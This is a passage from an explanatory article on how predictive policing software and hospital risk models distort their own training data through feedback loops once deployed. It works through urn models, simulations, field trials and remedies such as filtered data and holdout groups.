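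- Only discovered incidents enter the record, and they stay there forever.

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Each incident is a ball whose colour represents its district. The officer draws a ball to choose where to go, and each incident the officer discovers there adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the crime rates are equal and each district starts with one recorded incident. If the first discovery is in district A, the record becomes 2 to 1 and A receives 2/3 of the visits. The next discovery has a 2/3 chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of being in B, which would return it to 1/2. A's expected share is therefore still 2/3, so the feedback strength is 1 and nothing pulls the share back towards 1/2.

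Each new incident also changes the shares less than the one before, so they gradually settle. From this start, A's final share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. With a longer history, the final share depends less on chance and stays closer to the starting share. The two Oakland districts with the most drug incidents had 609 and 379 on record. If their true crime rates were equal, the first district's share would still settle at about 62 per cent, give or take 1.5 points.

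With unequal rates, the district with more crime eventually receives almost every visit, however small the difference. Suppose the rates are 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, so B should receive 52.4 per cent of patrols. The effect is easiest to see if each forecast uses only the previous round's discoveries. With 1,000 patrols per round, the expected numbers are:

| Round | Patrols in A and B | Incidents found in A and B | B's share of the next patrols |
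|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 and 500 | 50 and 55 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 and 524 | 47.6 and 57.6 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 452 and 548 | 45.2 and 60.2 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 429 and 571 | 42.9 and 62.8 | 59.4% |

The first forecast is correct because the patrols were equal. After that, each round multiplies the ratio of B's patrols to A's by 1.1 again, as if the same difference in crime were new evidence. B receives 72 per cent of patrols after ten rounds and 99 per cent after fifty.

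The urn changes far more slowly because it keeps every past incident. If each district starts with 100 incidents, B's share typically reaches 60 per cent only when the record has grown to about 14,000 incidents, and 90 per cent only after more than three trillion. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a police department would see if it kept all its data and the districts were this similar.

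The effect is much faster when incident rates differ more between districts and when old incidents are discarded sooner. In simulations based on the two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and gave each old incident a 1 per cent chance of being removed each day. The first district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but its share approached 100 per cent within 1,000 days. When they tested PredPol's algorithm with a training window of 180 days, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct proportions.

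### Discarding incidents where patrols are common

Ensign and colleagues' correction filters the forecasting algorithm's training data without changing the algorithm. If the officer had a 90 per cent chance of visiting a district, the program discards 90 per cent of the incidents discovered there.

Suppose A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols and B receives 100, with the same crime rates as before. Officers find 90 incidents in A and 11 in B. The program keeps a tenth of the first group and nine tenths of the second, or 9 and 9.9 on average, which restores the correct ratio of 10 to 11. In general, if p is A's share of patrols, the expected numbers kept per patrol are

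A: p × (rate in A) × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × (rate in B) × p

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so it cancels in their ratio, which then depends only on the crime rates. In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol's forecasts close to the right proportions, although PredPol's remained noisy.

The correction discards about four fifths of the incidents in this example. Dividing each district's incident count by its probability of being patrolled would keep them all, giving 90/0.9 = 100 and 11/0.1 = 110. But both methods work only if every district has some chance of being patrolled. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked squares learns nothing about the others, and reweighting can't supply the missing incidents. The department would have to send some patrols at random.

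### How much residents' reports help

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so reports provide an outside signal. Let w be the weight of reports in the training data and x be B's share of patrols. If reports also match the true crime rates, the expected additions to the record are

A: 0.10 × [(1 − w)(1 − x) + w]

B: 0.11 × [(1 − w)x + w]

The loop settles when B's share of these additions equals x.

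| Weight of reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 10% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports do not remove the error entirely, but in this example it is just over one percentage point with equal weights. With the Oakland rates it is larger, and the first district would receive about 60 per cent of patrols instead of 56.7 per cent.

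Victims and witnesses report about 80 per cent of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene report about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The feedback loop in which officers discover crimes where a forecast sends them is therefore probably weak for burglary or car theft.

Crime reports are also biased, because some communities call the police less often. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data from its 19 urban districts, where the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent. They used only reported crimes to train a model similar to PredPol's and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, in a simulation where patrols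 did not affect the data.

Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims reported crimes, received only a fifth of the hot spots its actual crime justified, while Kennedy, where 28 per cent reported them, received 26 per cent too many. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the correct number, but the adjusted forecasts often selected the wrong squares within a district. A filter like Ensign and colleagues' would not help, because the missing reports do not depend on patrols.

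Residents' crime reports may themselves depend partly on policing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents report more crime when they see the police as fair. If heavy patrols damage that trust, reports could fall in the places police visit most, which would weaken the loop but make the records less accurate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for districts whose reporting differs from that of similar districts, but warns that the difference does not show how much crime goes unreported.

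### A simulation with Baltimore's records

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with simpler maps of where crime had been densest, in eight settings that varied the number of officers, type of crime and reporting rate. One officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a nearby crime, two had 75 per cent and three had 87.5 per cent. Each extra officer therefore added fewer detections than the one before, unlike in the urn model.

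PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but with it the distribution of police between neighbourhoods, relative to crime, became more unequal over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with maps based on the latest month of crime, and in three with maps based on at least a year. Using a longer crime history seems to slow the feedback loop here too, though PredPol also used the longer history and gave recent crimes more weight.

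The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, while with all crimes they shifted towards white ones in most settings. Semsar and colleagues treated the crime records as complete and accurate, so any bias already in them counted as real crime. Crime patterns also changed during the 300 days, which makes it hard to tell how much of each trend came from feedback.

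### The randomised trial in Los Angeles

Field evidence comes mainly from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests under the two kinds of map. The figures below show Black, Latino and white people's shares of arrests across each division, first on the analyst's days and then on the algorithm's.

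| Division | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5%, 10.8% | 68.9%, 69.2% | 19.6%, 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | 14.9%, 14.9% | 57.4%, 57.5% | 27.6%, 27.6% |
| Southwest | 66.4%, 67.3% | 29.7%, 30.0% | 3.9%, 2.7% |

The differences were not statistically significant. But most of these arrests took place outside the boxes, so a change inside them would hardly show in the table. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days; in Southwest they rose from 102 to 208. Reported crime inside the boxes was also about twice as high, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. The Black share of arrests in Southwest's boxes rose from 70 to 76 per cent. The test across all three divisions found no significant difference in the boxes either, but with so few arrests it could have missed a moderate one.

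The trial could not show what many rounds of retraining would do. The two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, so incidents recorded on one day's patrols could later influence both the algorithm and the analyst. A test of the loop would have to use each method in its own districts, with its own records, for years. The analyst's maps could also have shared the algorithm's bias. The algorithm trained on reported burglaries and vehicle crimes, so arrests for other offences did not enter its data. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests.

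Patrols may also prevent crime, which would lower later forecasts for the same place. At average patrol levels, reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analyst's, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference between the two. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols there, so arrests could have added almost nothing to later training data.

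### Systems in use

A forecast can't affect the records if officers ignore it. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that officers usually spent little time in PredPol's boxes, and that much of the recorded time came from cars passing through or out of service. The review cautioned against strong conclusions about the effect on crime. The department stopped using PredPol in 2020, according to Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways*.

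In Plainfield, New Jersey, the feedback loop barely operated because the forecasts had almost no effect on where police went. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's software made for the city in 2018. Officers had visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidental. Fewer than 100 forecasts matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Most could not have matched one, since the software made about 80 forecasts a day and residents never reported more than 22 crimes in one day. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. A larger firm, SoundThinking, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

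Other systems remain in use. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that almost three quarters of British police forces had tried to predict crime. Of the 33 forces it identified, 32 had used forecasts or risk profiles of places, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*. Amnesty argues that these systems create a feedback loop of over-policing, but a count of forces does not measure the strength of that loop. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still described the results of place-based forecasting as mixed in July 2026.

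Some newer systems select people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's coverage of predictive policing described US Border Patrol units that analyse financial records and other data to suggest drivers for local police to stop. If such a unit trained its next model on the results of these stops, the training data would show what officers found only in the cars they searched.

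## Hospital risk models retrained after they change treatment

A hospital risk model estimates how likely a patient is to die, develop kidney failure or need emergency care. Doctors use the estimate to decide whom to treat, so the hospital's later records partly reflect what the model predicted. If a warning leads to treatment that saves the patient, the records show a high-risk patient who came to no harm, and a model retrained on them rates similar patients as safer. If a warning is false, doctors who trust it may record the diagnosis it suggests or change the patient's care in a way that makes it come true. The next model then trains on a label that the false warning helped produce. Both problems can occur even when the hospital records an outcome for every patient, so they don't depend on the selective recording found in crime data.

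### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Suppose a group of patients has a 40 per cent risk of a serious complication under ordinary care, and doctors treat them more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, so that

observed risk = 0.4 − 0.8 × predicted risk

The first model trains on records from before anyone used a score, so it predicts 0.40. Doctors respond, and only 8 per cent of patients have the complication. A model retrained on those patients predicts 0.08, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 0.34. The next two predictions are 0.34 and 0.13, and the sequence settles at 0.22. These predictions follow the one-number map with s = 0.4 and b = −0.8.

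When the model predicts a risk of 0.22, 22 per cent of patients have the complication, so the model is performatively stable, but it understates the untreated risk by almost half. Patients did much better under the original prediction of 0.40, when only 8 per cent had the complication, although that low rate made the prediction look badly wrong.

If treatment lowers the actual risk by more than the predicted risk, the predictions do not settle. With 1.2 in place of 0.8, a prediction of 0.40 leads to enough treatment to prevent every complication. The next model therefore predicts zero, doctors give no extra treatment, and the risk returns to 0.40. Patients with the same symptoms get intensive treatment under one model and no extra treatment under the next. The same happens more slowly when the first prediction is closer to the fixed point. A first prediction of 0.20 is followed by 0.16, 0.21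 and 0.15, and the swings widen until the predictions alternate between zero and 0.40.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved more generally that predictions end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at the fixed point, when two conditions hold. Higher scores must always lead to more treatment, and a small change in the score near the fixed point must change the risk after treatment by a larger amount. Moving each prediction only halfway to its retrained value would stop the swings in this example, but the predictions would settle at 0.18, still far below the untreated risk.

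Suppose a drug makes emergency admission more likely, a risk score correctly reflects this, and doctors take high-risk patients off the drug. Many patients who were on the drug when they were scored then avoid admission, so a retrained score underestimates the drug's risk. Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once doctors change treatment based on the model's predictions, which might lead a hospital to keep the inferior method.

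### How false alarms become labels

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated what happens when doctors trust false alarms. In its main example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch from curative to palliative care, and the patient dies. The simulation used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, with a death rate of about 10 per cent. For each wrongly predicted death, it changed the label from "survived" to "died" with a probability equal to the clinicians' assumed trust, which ranged from 50 to 100 per cent.

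The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of patients flagged as likely to die among those who would survive. After each update, the researchers reset the model's threshold so that this rate was 20 per cent on the accumulated records, including the corrupted ones.

A simpler version shows why this fails. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold using only the latest records, and the model always ranks patients in the same order. Of 900 patients who would survive, the first model flags 180. With full trust, all 180 enter the records as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. To flag 20 per cent of those, the hospital has to lower the threshold until it includes another 144 people. The model now flags 324 of every 900 patients who would survive, or 36 per cent, while the records still show 20 per cent. If F is the true false positive rate and q is the clinicians' trust, then

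F(next) = 0.2 + 0.8q F(now)

| Trust | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 34% | 45% | 52% | 71% |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 100% |

The feedback strength is 0.8q, which is always below 1, so the loop is stable, but with full trust it settles on a model that flags everyone. In the full simulation, the false positive rate also kept rising under full trust, and scepticism slowed the rise considerably.

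The AUC, a common accuracy measure, can completely miss a rising false positive rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher score than one who survives, so it depends only on the ranking and doesn't change when the threshold is lowered. In one test with logistic regression, the AUC stayed level over about 50 updates while the false positive rate kept climbing. Other models also got worse at ranking. A random forest retrained every year did better than one that was never retrained if the labels were clean, but worse if its own errors entered the labels.

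Ranking patients accurately by risk can even be a sign that a model is causing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that uses predicted survival to allocate a cancer therapy. The hospital withholds the therapy from patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the worst outlook, but they are the only ones who would benefit. Their survival falls further below that of patients with slower-growing tumours, and the model still separates the two groups well.

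Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. An unexplained improvement after deployment may mean that the labels have started to reflect the model's predictions. How far the model's errors increase before the test detects the problem depends on the amount of original data. In one experiment, the false positive rate of a model trained on 100 records had risen from 5 to 25 per cent by the time the test detected the problem, after 40 new records. With 1,000 original records, detection took 440 new records, but the rate was still about 5 per cent.

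### Choices that slow the spread of errors

The same group called this process error amplification in a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), and looked for choices that limit it. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a positive label. On the intensive-care records, the threshold that maximised a standard score at the start had a false positive rate of 19 per cent. A threshold with a rate of 9 per cent performed slightly worse at first but led to better models in later years.

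Simpler models also stayed accurate for longer under feedback. Without feedback, a network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. When feedback introduced errors into the labels, the network deteriorated much faster because it could fit those errors more closely. Standard methods for preventing overfitting substantially reduced the damage.

Keeping old data also helped. Frequent updates did more harm than rare ones when the program trained only on a recent window of records, but not when it kept all its earlier records. Hospitals therefore face a dilemma, because discarding old records is also a way to adapt quickly when patients or record systems change.

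None of three methods for finding the corrupted labels afterwards did better than chance on a small set of credit records. The most effective fix for the hospital data was to retrain the model without any of the patients it had flagged. This removes the false death labels, but it also removes the real deaths that the model predicted correctly.

### Several models in the same intensive-care unit

A model can also spoil the training data of a different model. Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results of three scenarios:

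| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once after use | 9 to 39% of its specificity |
| Train a new mortality model after a kidney model has been in use | 8 to 15% of its specificity |
| Use both models at once | 1 to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The retraining comparison held sensitivity, the share of real cases detected, at 90 per cent, according to HealthDay. The retrained model therefore still flagged most of the patients who died, but it raised more false alarms. For example, if specificity starts at 80 per cent and falls by a tenth, to 72 per cent, false alarms among 1,000 survivors rise from 200 to 280.

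In the second scenario, the kidney model is not retrained. Preventing a complication can also prevent a death it would have caused, so the death records change even though no model has yet predicted death. In the third scenario, treatment prompted by one model makes the other's prediction out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* notes that predictions would then need new data, which can be costly or impractical to gather.

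### Simulated doctors and real ones

Vaid's group and Adam's group both used real patients' records but simulated how doctors would respond to the predictions. Their results show what could happen if doctors responded as assumed, but real doctors may respond much less.

Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Chicago in which a high predicted risk of kidney injury triggered an early consultation with a kidney specialist. The consultations did not improve the main measure of kidney function. Rates of moderate or severe injury in the two groups were 19 and 13 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*. Doctors followed few of the specialists' 270 recommendations. The feedback loop is stronger when warnings change outcomes more. If they barely change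 outcomes, the feedback strength is near zero and retraining does little harm.

Family doctors in Scotland can see a monthly score, SPARRA, for each patient's risk of emergency admission in the coming year. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained version 4 on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when version 3 was already in use. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4's group included about 4,000 more who were later admitted or died. Part of that advantage could come from the feedback loop, because any admissions that doctors prevented by using version 3 would have made its predictions look less accurate.

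Hospitals could avoid retraining altogether, and in Scotland this might reduce accuracy only slightly for a few years. A model trained on data up to 2015 showed no significant loss of accuracy by 2017 as long as it received up-to-date patient information. Elsewhere the loss can be larger. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023 and found an average AUC of 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 without. The replayed predictions could not affect anyone's treatment, so retraining might help less when predictions do affect treatment.

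### Recording treatment and keeping labels independent

If the records show who received which treatment, a model can estimate what would have happened without treatment. In the first example, this would recover the untreated risk of 0.40. But doctors usually treat the patients who worry them most, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients can make a helpful treatment look harmful. It is also hard to record how much a score influenced a decision. Training only on patients who had a score but no treatment does not solve the problem, since doctors may have left them untreated for reasons missing from the records.

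Adam and colleagues point out that if a model only recommends diagnostic tests, a hospital can ask doctors afterwards whether each test was necessary and correct the labels. If the model influences treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and the prediction may bias doctors' later opinions. For these cases, the researchers suggest recording the doctor's opinion before the prediction appears and again just afterwards, which shows how far the model changed it. Doing this for every patient would disrupt work, so they propose a random sample. Comparing the doctors' opinions with the predictions helps identify unreliable predictions, and the hospital can leave those cases out of the next training set.

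A hospital can also run a model silently, without showing staff its predictions. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day test of this kind in a children's intensive-care unit. Because staff did not see the predictions, the model did not affect outcomes, but a hospital also can't learn from such a test how doctors will respond to the model.

### Withholding scores from a random group

A hospital can keep collecting suitable data by withholding the score for a random holdout group and retraining only on those patients. Their doctors still give them whatever treatment they would choose without the score. In the first example, suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients are in the holdout group. About 400 of them have the complication, as do 720 of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,120, compared with the roughly 2,220 at which ordinary retraining settles. Keeping the first model unchanged would result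 in only 800, so withholding scores is worthwhile only if the underlying risk changes enough to make that model out of date.

The group's size involves a trade-off, which Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express as

total cost = n × (cost without a score) + (N − n) × (cost with a score trained on n patients)

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and withholds risk scores from a holdout group of n patients, whose data it uses to train the score for everyone else. Going without a score causes 1 unit of harm per patient, and errors in the score cause 100/n units for each patient who receives one. The total harm is 10,000 units with a holdout group of 100, 1,900 with a group of 1,000 and 5,100 with a group of 5,000.

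Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, if the untreated risk drifts gradually and a more accurate score always helps more, the extra harm from imperfect scores can grow more slowly than the population. With 1,000 times as many patients, the harm would be about 100 times as great. If a hospital either never updates the score or retrains it on all patients, the harm grows at least in proportion to the population. A practical difficulty is that doctors may learn what the score tends to flag and apply that knowledge to patients in the holdout group.

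### Who should go without a score?

Randomised trials usually rely on equipoise, uncertainty among doctors about which treatment is better. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that a holdout group lacks this justification once a score has been shown to help. Its members give up a likely benefit so that future patients can have a more accurate score.

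Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but patients who agree may differ from those who decline, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for the others. Withholding the score from randomly chosen hospitals or regions would give everyone in the same place the same care, but care would then depend on where people live, and the chosen places might not be typical.

Chislett and colleagues think a holdout group could be acceptable for SPARRA, because emergency admission is rarely imminent and doctors have other information. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient could die within hours of a missed warning, and patients that ill may be unable to give meaningful consent.

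That objection assumes the alerts help. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the Epic model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and issued alerts in 18 per cent of all admissions. If doctors are unsure whether such a model improves care, a randomised comparison is easier to defend. Once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives, withholding them is much harder to justify, even though effective alerts also distort the training data most.
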